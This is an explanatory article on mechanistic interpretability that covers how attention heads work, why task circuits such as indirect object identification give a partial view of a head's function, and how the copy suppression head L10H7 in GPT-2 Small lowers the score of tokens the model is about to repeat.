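# What attention heads are for: general-purpose functions in language models, and the case of copy suppression

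## What does an attention head do, and what does training ask of it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017 that stacks layers of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Engineers design the layout, but training sets the numbers inside it, so nobody knows in advance what any particular head will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Progress on explaining whole heads has been slow. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues published *Copy Suppression* in 2023, they knew of no earlier work that had explained the main role of any component of a large language model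 across its whole training distribution.

### Next-token prediction

A model takes in text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The cuts can be odd. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. At each position the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the average penalty over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss:

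loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token | tokens before it)

Here N is the number of predictions and the logarithm is natural. The loss on a single prediction is 0 if the model gives the correct token probability 1, about 0.69 if it gives it 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text.

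Most of this work uses GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues measured its loss on web text at roughly 3.03, which means that, out of some fifty thousand candidate tokens, it typically gives the correct one a probability of about one in twenty (a geometric mean).

The loss formula includes only the correct token's probability, but the probabilities at each position must sum to one. A component can therefore lower the loss by raising the correct token's score or by lowering the scores of wrong tokens.

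### The residual stream

Inside the model, each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Every head and every MLP layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back into it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. Whatever one component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

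After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score per token. Each token has its own direction in the unembedding, and its logit is high when the stream points in that direction. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. A researcher can read from a single head's term how much that head raised or lowered the score of "Paris". But just before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation rescales the whole stream by a factor that depends on everything in it. Researchers usually hold that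 factor at the value it had on the prompt in question, which makes the sum exact.

### One head, step by step

Suppose a head is working at position i. It can draw on position i itself and on all earlier positions, never on later ones.

1. The head multiplies the stream at position i by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query, and the stream at each available position j by another, W_K, to get a key.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (scaled by a constant). A high score marks a good match.
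3. A softmax over positions turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
4. The head multiplies the stream at each position by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value, and averages the values using the attention weights.
5. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps that average back to the full width of the stream, and the head adds the result at position i.

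"Attention" in this setting means nothing more than those weights. The last two steps collapse into one expression, because applying W_V and then W_O is the same as applying a single matrix, W_OV:

output at i = Σ (over j ≤ i) A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j)

A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and x(j) is the stream at the source position j. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, also combine into a single matrix, W_QK, so the score between positions i and j is x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j).

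A head's QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and its OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, save every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they analyse, which have attention heads but no MLPs, the rest of the computation is then linear, and a source token's effect on the output depends only on that token and how much attention it gets.

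This separation causes a particular kind of error in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" when it does. This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. They guess that the head still improves the model's predictions overall.

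In a deeper model, the stream at a late layer holds both the word at that position and whatever the earlier layers have added, including a partly formed prediction of the next token. A late head can therefore match on that prediction as well as on the words.

### Tools for measuring a head

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the unembedding to the stream after each layer of GPT-2, instead of only after the last. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess in the middle layers was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". Researchers apply the same method to the output of one head to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses.

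The lens's inventor warned that the stream probably carries information that no list of favoured tokens would reveal. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of language model.

Applying the lens to one head and one token gives the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through later components. A head can also have an indirect effect, by writing something that later heads and MLPs use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definitions from the theory of causation. The total effect of changing a component includes every path from that component to the output, the direct effect includes only the path that skips later components, and the indirect effect includes all the other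 paths.

The total effect of removing a component is often smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also break whatever depends on that component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small worked example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head's contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the computation restore the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On prompts that call for a known fact, the direct effect exceeded the total effect for most prompts and layers. A claim that a head "matters" therefore needs to specify whether it is based on the direct or the total effect.

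Researchers measure a head's total effect by removing the head, which is usually called ablation. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "the" on one prompt, and 1.2 on average. Mean ablation leaves the 1.2 in place, so the measured loss is 0.3, the part specific to that prompt. Replacing the output with zeros would give a loss of 1.5. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on unrelated text.

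The choice of ablation method affects the result. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zero ablation can push a model into states it never reaches on real text. Rushing and Nanda found a subtler problem in one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They looked at the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. Ablating the head shrank the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplified everything that remained. This happened on all of those tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Some apparent self-repair therefore involves no other head or MLP. Mean ablation would also make a useful head look idle if the head wrote the same vector everywhere.

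The last tool compares whole sets of predictions. If p is the model's original distribution over next tokens and q is the distribution after an ablation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and altered ones of 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is about 0.082. (In the other direction it is about 0.087, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense.)

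KL divergence measures how much ablating a head changes the model's predictions, regardless of which token was correct. Loss depends on the correct token, so it shows whether the head is useful. In the example, the ablation raises the loss if the first token comes next and lowers it if the second does, but the KL divergence is the same in both cases. Ablating a head that helps on half of a text and hurts on the other half could therefore have almost no effect on average loss but produce a large KL divergence.

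### GPT-2 Small and the naming of heads

Much of the evidence about heads comes from GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four sizes of GPT-2 that Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). It has 12 layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The paper's figure of 117 million parameters is a miscount; the correct figure is 124 million, as in Azure AI's catalogue entry, *gpt2*. MosaicML, a maker of model-training software, lists 12 heads per layer for a GPT-2 of this size, which makes 144 heads in all.

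Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from zero. L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, which makes it the eighth head in the eleventh of the twelve layers. Some papers write it as 10.7.

GPT-2 Small is tiny and old by current standards, but it remains popular for practical reasons. OpenAI released the weights, so anyone can inspect the model, and it is small enough that running it thousands of times with one head altered takes little compute. Its training text, WebText, came from slightly over 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. An open replication called OpenWebText lets researchers test a head on text like its training data. Once several groups have studied the same 144 heads, researchers can also check a new finding about one of them against older findings.

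### The question

Training adjusts all of those heads together with the rest of the model to reduce the average loss, without a separate objective for any head. It doesn't guarantee that every head is needed. Ferrando and colleagues recount early studies in which removing a significant fraction of a model's heads did little harm to its performance. Rushing and Nanda found that heads have sizeable direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so a researcher who picks a few prompts can easily miss what a head mostly does or mistake an unusual case for the rule.

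Researchers have proposed functions for a few heads. Induction heads continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. L10H7 mainly does what McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression, which lowers the score of a token that the model is about to repeat. Both descriptions are meant to hold for ordinary text in general, not just one kind of sentence. Most heads have no such description, and it is still unclear what each of them does to lower the average loss across everything the model was trained to predict.

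## Why does a head's part in one task not show what the head is for?

Most descriptions of individual heads come from studies of a single task. Researchers pick something narrow that a model does well, search for the components that do it, and describe each component by what it contributes. The components they end up with make up a task circuit. In the best-known study of this kind, from 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as:

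> When Anna and Tom arrived at the office, Tom handed the keys to

The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object of "handed", so the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI.

### How researchers find a task circuit

The search needs a number that shows how well the model is doing. For IOI this is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Anna") − logit("Tom")

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3 makes "Anna" about 20 times as probable as "Tom". A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference. This keeps the search focused on how the model chooses between the two names, but it also misses any head that only helps predict that a name comes next.

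The next step is patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the standard recipe. The researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that has the same form but a different answer. Here that could be "When Anna and Tom arrived at the office, Anna handed the keys to", where the answer is "Tom". The researcher runs the model on both versions, then reruns the original with one head's output swapped in from the corrupted run. If the logit difference drops, that head carried information the model uses to choose the name. Repeating this for every head gives a list of candidates. A good circuit should be necessary, meaning the model fails at the task without it, and sufficient, meaning the circuit can do the task on its own.

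The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, but its main steps are fairly simple. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. Others, at the last position, use this to make later heads, called name movers, attend less to "Tom". The name movers attend mostly to "Anna" and copy it, which raises its logit. Backup name movers start copying the name when researchers ablate the ordinary name movers.

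### Two puzzles

Two heads in the circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, are negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to "Anna" from the last position, but they lower its logit, even though "Anna" is the right answer. McDougall and colleagues note that the effect is too small to change the model's answer. It is still odd, because it makes the loss on this prompt slightly worse, and training adjusts every head to reduce the average loss. For example, if the rest of the model produces a logit difference of 4 and a negative name mover takes off 1, the model still answers "Anna", but the odds in favour of "Anna" over "Tom" fall from about 55 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

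Indirect object identification (IOI) prompts can't show what the head is for, because several different algorithms would look the same on them. The head might lower the scores of indirect objects, of names, or of whatever it attends to. It might hold back predictions that are too confident. It might also do something generally useful that does harm in unusual cases such as IOI. In every prompt, the correct answer is both a name and the indirect object, so the data never separate these properties.

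Olsson and colleagues reported something similar in 2022 while studying induction heads. A common test for induction gives the model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. During the second pass, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that came after it more likely, which is always the correct prediction on this data. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads also detect the repetition but make that token less likely. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

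Taken separately, these findings suggest two specialised kinds of head, one for a point of grammar and one for repeated sequences. McDougall and colleagues suspected a connection, so they scored heads from several model families on both tasks by how strongly each head's direct effect went against the correct token. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the scores correlated strongly. McDougall and colleagues attribute both behaviours to copy suppression, and they warn that a researcher with only one of the datasets might have wrongly concluded that the heads relied on details of that task.

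### What counts as a general-purpose function

A description of a head's general-purpose function has to do three things:

1. Give a trigger, meaning the condition under which the head acts, without reference to any task.
2. Give the effect on the model's prediction when that condition holds.
3. Come with a measurement of how much of the head's behaviour over general text it accounts for.

"Copies whichever of the two names occurs only once" describes a name mover well on IOI prompts, but it isn't a general-purpose function because most text doesn't contain two names and a choice between them. "Copies what it attends to" would apply to any text, but it doesn't specify what the head attends to or when. The usual description of an induction head includes both the trigger and the effect. When the current token has occurred before, the head makes the token that followed it then more likely. Researchers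 still have to measure how much of any particular head's behaviour fits this description.

That measurement matters because a description can be true and still cover very little of what the head does. Suppose a head noticeably changes the prediction at 20,000 positions in a sample of web text, and 20 of those positions are in sentences like the IOI prompts. A perfect account of the head's part in IOI would cover 0.1% of those 20,000 positions.

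McDougall and colleagues set themselves much the same standard but don't fully meet it. They say they can't explain precisely when copy suppression occurs in different contexts or how strong it will be, so even their account of what triggers it is incomplete.

### Heads that turn up in many circuits

One possible way to find general functions is to study many tasks and look for heads that keep turning up. In an early example from 2023, Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small, with the circuit for naming the colour of an object. The two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. Later work found similar overlaps between circuits for continuing different kinds of sequence, and between circuits for different ways of editing a string of text.

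When different tasks use the same components, the tasks may share an algorithm, or the model may need those components for almost everything. Li and Subramani argue that the studies can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires comparing tasks that have little to do with each other.

They did this with six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked every head and MLP layer using a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

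The main measure is what Li and Subramani call the specificity gap:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated) − (average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is ablated)

If circuits were specific to their tasks, the gap would be large. With one way of ranking components it averaged 0.7 percentage points, and with another 5.4. In other words, ablating some other task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The main exception was addition. When the researchers ablated only the components that belonged to the addition circuit and not to the circuit of a comparison task, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. (These tests set outputs to zero, but mean ablation gave similar specificity gaps.)

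The choice of ranking method also mattered more than it should. One measure of overlap divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. By this measure, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Whether a head counts as part of a task's circuit therefore depends a good deal on how the researcher looked for the circuit.

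These results are limited evidence about heads because MLP layers account for much of the overlap. In the study's two Gemma models, the first method produced circuits made up almost entirely of MLP layers (93.5% and 98.5%). The results therefore don't overturn the finding about heads in GPT-2 Medium, but they do show that overlap between circuits isn't enough to establish a shared algorithm.

Li and Subramani also looked at which components all six circuits shared in one model, Llama-3.2-3B. They found 17, of which 14 were MLP layers and only three were heads, although the circuit for a single example contained between 42 and 53 heads on average, depending on the task. To see what the three heads were doing, they ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attended from the last position.

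| Head | Attention to the start-of-text marker | Attention to the body of the prompt | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% | Behaves as an attention sink |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% | Attends to answer labels in multiple-choice tasks more than roughly nine in ten heads do |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% | Puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI |

The number of circuits a head appears in can be a misleading guide to its function. L4H10 appears in all six circuits, yet it sends most of its attention to an attention sink, a position that receives much attention while contributing almost nothing. Li and Subramani suggest that L15H18 attends to whichever tokens matter for the current task, and they regard this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. But this description still defines the head's trigger by reference to a task. Attention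 patterns also don't show what the head writes, and six sets of short prompts are very different from general text.

In a second study, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention patterns to test their effect on translations that depend on an earlier sentence. For example, English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The researchers gave the model several versions of a translation that differed in one word and counted the model as correct if it assigned the highest probability to the right version. Then they forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen earlier token, such as the noun, and measured whether accuracy improved.

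A full search would have taken a lot of computation, so Maka and colleagues used gradients to predict which combinations of head and token relation would help, and for most of the phenomena they tested only the top 3%. This let them cover 50 scenarios across four models and translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. In EuroLLM 1.7B, forcing head 6 of layer 18 to attend to an earlier cue raised accuracy on German pronouns by 3 points, from 83.1%. This head and a few others also helped with other relations, languages and kinds of ambiguity, and the researchers describe them as "general-purpose".

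This is a weaker sense of the term, because the test shows that a head *would* help if it attended to a particular place, which it may not do when the model runs normally. Conversely, the study found that head 9 of layer 14 attended strongly to the ambiguous word in the English sentence, but changing the strength of that attention had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Maka and colleagues think other heads may do the same job, which would make this one redundant. Either way, the result is a reason not to infer a function for L15H18 from its attention alone.

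They also tried their method on IOI, and the result is relevant to the negative name movers. The logit difference improved most, by more than 57%, when they forced a head to attend to the first mention of the *wrong* name while the model was predicting the answer. This would make sense if the head's output makes the model less likely to predict the name it attends to, either directly or through later heads. Changing only the attention can't show which.

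Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) use "general" in an even narrower sense in *Failure by Interference*. They tested seven models on lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing brackets. Each ending is a single token, so the model has four candidates. For every head, they applied the logit lens to its output and checked whether the correct ending scored higher than the other three. They counted a head as accurate on a sub-task if this was true at least 70% of the time.

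Very few heads did well on more than one sub-task. Of the 5,520 heads in the seven models, 145 were accurate by this standard on exactly one sub-task, 22 on two, one on three and one on all four. The head that was accurate on all four, L30H0 in CodeLlama-7b, was right almost 100% of the time, better than the full model's average of 96%. It mainly attends to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

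The heads that passed only one sub-task show how a narrow test can mislead. A head that always favoured a single closing bracket, whatever the code, would get a perfect score on the one-bracket prompts and zero on the rest. Someone who used only those prompts might think the head keeps track of brackets. This is a practical concern, because Rai and colleagues found that components often raised wrong endings along with the right one, and that none raised the right one with high precision. The objection doesn't apply to L30H0, because no fixed preference could pass all four sub-tasks. But those sub-tasks are versions of one artificial task, and they don't show how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary code or prose has to do with brackets.

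### Why researchers start from tasks anyway

Starting from a task, rather than from the whole training distribution, makes it easier to know what to measure and which head to measure it on. IOI has a correct answer and one natural wrong answer, both single tokens, so the logit difference is easy to define. It is also easy to write a corrupted prompt that changes only the relevant fact. At most positions in web text, there are many reasonable next tokens and no obvious way to corrupt the context so that only one thing changes.

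Studying individual tasks has also led to unexpected findings. Nobody set out to find heads that oppose correct answers, and they would have been hard to notice without a clear metric. Researchers discovered backup name movers because the model kept working after they ablated the heads that seemed to matter.

A description that fits a head's behavior on one task may not fit the head in general. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit could appear to respond to one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The negative name movers could be misdescribed in the same way, because "lowers the correct name" is accurate on every IOI prompt but would be a poor guide to what the heads do elsewhere.

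Task-based searches can also miss components, so the circuit they find may be incomplete even as an account of its own task. McDougall and colleagues point out that an automated method may miss negative heads if it only looks for components that help with the task, and that self-repair by backup heads can distort ablation results.

It therefore seems best to treat a head's part in a task as a starting point for investigation. Patching on IOI is a good way to find that L10H7 does something unusual, but finding out what the head is for requires studying it on text that nobody selected to test a particular behavior.

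### An open question

It is still unclear how far heads specialise by task or subject matter. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour building blocks that a model can reuse for many behaviours, in which case the components common to many circuits would be worth studying in their own right. They leave the 14 MLP layers and the other models to future work. Maka and colleagues also leave to future work what their "general-purpose" heads write that helps in such different settings.

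McDougall and colleagues give a safety reason for wanting explanations that hold over a wide range of text. If researchers understand the mechanism behind a behaviour, they may be able to predict what a model will do on inputs unlike those it saw in training, including inputs designed to make it fail. An explanation tested only on IOI prompts can't help much with that. This argument is reasonable, but understanding one head in GPT-2 Small doesn't test it. Larger models are harder cases, because researchers would need to know how their many heads act together on an unfamiliar input.

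Researchers also have no agreed measure of how much remains to be explained. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the copy suppression paper, compiled a list of 200 open problems that many newcomers to the field have used. More than a year and a half later, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list of projects because many of the ideas in Nanda's no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. One of its projects would estimate how much of a very small language model's performance researchers currently understand. They would write ordinary code for every word-sequence statistic, simple induction head and other rule they can find in the model's weights, then compare how well the code and the model predict text.

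## How does copy suppression work in GPT-2 Small?

GPT-2 Small correctly completes "All's fair in love and" with "war". When researchers ablate L10H7, the model predicts "love" instead. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the blog post that accompanied the copy suppression paper, takes its title from this mistake.

McDougall and colleagues described the head in a preprint in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. By their measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on web text. The algorithm has three steps:

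1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. At "and", they favour "love".
2. **Attention.** L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love", because "love" is what the model is about to predict.
3. **Suppression.** L10H7 writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

Only the second and third steps happen inside the head. The first triggers the head when a token that earlier layers predict is already in the text. "Fair" is in the text, but earlier layers don't predict it after "and", so it doesn't trigger the head. A head in the first layer couldn't run this algorithm because the residual stream there doesn't yet contain a prediction based on the rest of the text, but L10H7 comes after ten layers that can supply one.

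### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and that the model without L10H7 would give "love" a logit of 2, "war" 1 and "peace" 0. The head then lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5.

| Token | Logit without the head | Probability | Logit with the head | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 2 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.307 |
| war | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.506 |
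| peace | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.186 |

If the next word is "war", the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.68. The head doesn't change the logit of "war", and it needs no information about proverbs or which word should replace "love". The probability it takes from "love" goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already had, so "war", which the rest of the model had ranked second, gains the most.

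If the text did continue with "love", the head would raise the loss on that token from 0.41 to 1.18. In this example, the head lowers the average loss as long as "love" is the correct next token less than about 48% of the time.

### What the head does on web text

McDougall and colleagues give several examples from OpenWebText. In each of them the model was about to repeat a word and the head's suppression reduced the loss:

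| Text so far | Token the head suppressed | Token that came next |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | Adobe | passwords |
| "tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | Beijing | Northeastern |
| "successfully stopped cocaine and" | cocaine | alcohol |

The suppressed words include a company, a city and a drug, and their grammatical roles differ too. This already counts against the idea that the head specialises in indirect objects or people's names. But a few examples could be unrepresentative, so McDougall and colleagues also ran a test on a larger sample. They mean-ablated L10H7 across OpenWebText and found the 5% of completions where this raised the loss most. Those completions accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. The researchers took a sample of them and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each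 step:

1. At the input to L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the context among the model's ten most confident predictions.
2. That token was one of the two in the context that L10H7 attended to most.
3. That token was also among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. The third condition is strict, since a token picked at random from the vocabulary would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in the bottom ten. The first is looser, because a token can be tenth on the model's list and still have such a low probability that suppressing it would hardly change the loss. The sample also includes only completions where the head helped a lot, so the 80% figure doesn't describe what the head does on the other 95% of completions.

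McDougall and colleagues also measured the head's direct and indirect effects separately. Ablating only the direct path to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while ablating only the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. The larger increase lowers the geometric mean of the correct token's probability by about 1%, which is a small effect but comes from one head out of 144. Because most of the benefit comes through the direct path, a researcher can explain most of it without working out what later components do with the head's output.

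### What the head writes

The results of tests on text depend on which text the researchers choose, so McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in the head's weights. This let them check every token in the vocabulary, including ones that a sample of web text might contain rarely or never.

This requires a vector to represent each source token. The token's embedding may not be the best choice, because the stream has changed a good deal by layer 10. The first MLP layer seems to be especially important. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found in early tests that GPT-2 Small still did well at indirect object identification (IOI) when they removed any single MLP layer except the first. McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP layer added its output. The average loss on 3,000 documents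 fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers therefore seem to get a token's identity mostly from the first MLP layer's output.

McDougall and colleagues call this output the effective embedding. To compute it, they pass a token's embedding through the first MLP layer with attention switched off, so that it contains nothing about the surrounding text. They write it as MLP0(W_E), where W_E is the embedding matrix. With W_U for the unembedding and W_OV for the head's combined value and output matrices, the effect of attending to each token is

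W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

Read from right to left, this takes a source token, applies the head's OV circuit to it, and converts the result into logits. The product is a 50,257 by 50,257 table. Each column shows how every logit changes when the head puts all its attention on one source token, ignoring the scaling in the final normalisation. The diagonal entry is the effect on the source token's own logit. In the column for "love", for example, it shows how much attending to "love" changes the logit of "love".

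A head that copies would have large positive numbers on the diagonal. If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, its diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and among the 5% it suppresses most for 98.86%.

Many of the exceptions are function words. The tokens the head suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in", "to" and "a". Such words make up a tiny part of the vocabulary but a large part of ordinary writing. The 84.70% figure counts every token once, however common it is, so the percentage on real text could be quite different.

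To check this, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText and collected every pair of positions where L10H7 gave the source more than 10% of its attention. They then measured the direct effect of what the head moved from that source. In 78.24% of pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed, reasonably close to the figure from the weights. This check uses the actual residual stream at the source position, including everything earlier layers added to it.

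Sometimes the token that the head suppresses most is closely related to the source token. In 42% of pairs, the source was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was related to the source under rules written by McDougall and colleagues. The rules counted two tokens as related if they differed in capitalisation, a leading space, or whether they were singular or plural. Tokens also counted as related if they shared a root, as "drive" and "driver" do, or if one was a fragment of the other that the tokeniser had cut off.

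The head can suppress a token that is not identical to the one it attends to. In one example, the text mentions "America's private prisons" and later reaches "the biggest private". The head attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison". In another, "Berkeley" first appears without a space before it, so GPT-2 splits it into "Ber" and "keley". Later the head attends to "keley" and suppresses the single token " Berkeley".

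This happens partly because related tokens have similar vectors, so lowering one tends to lower the other. But the average cosine similarity between the source and the most suppressed token was only 0.520 in these cases, where 1 would mean the vectors pointed in the same direction. McDougall and colleagues don't think this similarity is enough to explain the pattern, and they suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better name for the algorithm. The word "semantic" slightly overstates what their rules cover, since they mostly link different forms of one word and wouldn't connect "prison" with "jail".

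### What the head attends to

The OV circuit only covers the third step. For the second, McDougall and colleagues needed to show that a prediction of "love" makes the head attend to "love". They used the corresponding expression for the QK circuit:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Each row represents a stream at the current position that contains only a prediction of one token, in the form of that token's unembedding vector. Each column represents a source token, in the form of its effective embedding. Each entry is the attention score the head would give that source token when the model makes that prediction. If the head attends most to the token that the model is predicting, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token did score highest among the 50,257 possible source tokens.

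This result has another possible explanation. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a *prediction* of "love" and the *word* "love" start out with closely related vectors. A head that simply matched similar vectors might therefore also have large numbers on its diagonal. It would attend from one "love" to an earlier "love", whatever the model was predicting.

As a control, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings for both the query and the key, so that the query represented the word at the current position instead of the prediction. If L10H7 only matched identical words, the diagonal should have dominated at least as strongly as before, but it was much weaker. They also ran the comparison on L3H0, a duplicate token head, the kind that detects repeated names in the IOI circuit. The table gives the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row, where 1 is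 the best possible match.

| Head | Query represents the predicted token | Query represents the current word |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | 78 |
| L3H0 | 1,910 | 2 |

L3H0 matches a word with the same word, while L10H7 matches a prediction with the predicted word. L10H7 also has some tendency to match a word with itself, since a rank of 78 out of 50,257 is far better than chance, but it matches predictions much more reliably. For name movers, no choice of query and key gave a median rank better than 561.

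An important weakness of this evidence is that the inputs are artificial. On real text, the stream at layer 10 never contains just one prediction or token. To test how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens the head attended to most in each of the 5% of completions where it was most useful. They kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the token's effective embedding. The head's attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a fall of 0.09. The median fall was 0.06 when they instead used a more realistic version of each token, which had passed through the earlier layers while attending only to itself and the start-of-text marker.

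The explanation of the query side was also incomplete. When the researchers kept only the part of the query input along the predicted token's unembedding vector, attention again fell sharply in many cases. Something else in the residual stream helps direct the head's attention, and they don't know what it represents. They have some evidence that it belongs to the same process, because it tends to matter on the same prompts as the unembedding direction. This overlap would be surprising if the head had an unrelated reason for attending to those tokens.

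*All's Fair in Love and Love* names this as the project's main limitation. The team long believed that the unembedding vector was the head's main query input, because all their experiments were consistent with that. They discovered otherwise only when they intervened on the stream directly. So the 95.72% figure shows what the head's weights match best in an idealised setting, not how often that match explains the head's attention on real text.

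### Why the head opposes the right name

This algorithm helps explain the negative name movers. In the prompt about Anna and Tom, the right answer is "Anna". Two of the name movers that copy it, L9H6 and L9H9, are in layer 9, so when L10H7 runs in the next layer, the model is already predicting a token that appears earlier in the text. L10H7 attends to "Anna" and lowers its logit, as it does with "love" in the proverb.

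Wang and colleagues had already found part of this in 2022. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. To test for suppression, they repeated the calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. The negative name movers passed 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. This showed that the heads push down names they attend to, but not why they attend to the right name or whether they do the same with other words. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads might help the model "hedge" against high-loss mistakes.

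L10H7 might attend to "Anna" because it is the indirect object or because the model is predicting it. Only in the second case should this preference disappear when the prediction is removed and the sentence stays the same. McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing only what the negative heads received from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' output on prompts that contained three random names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the right name and to the first mention of the wrong one, with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

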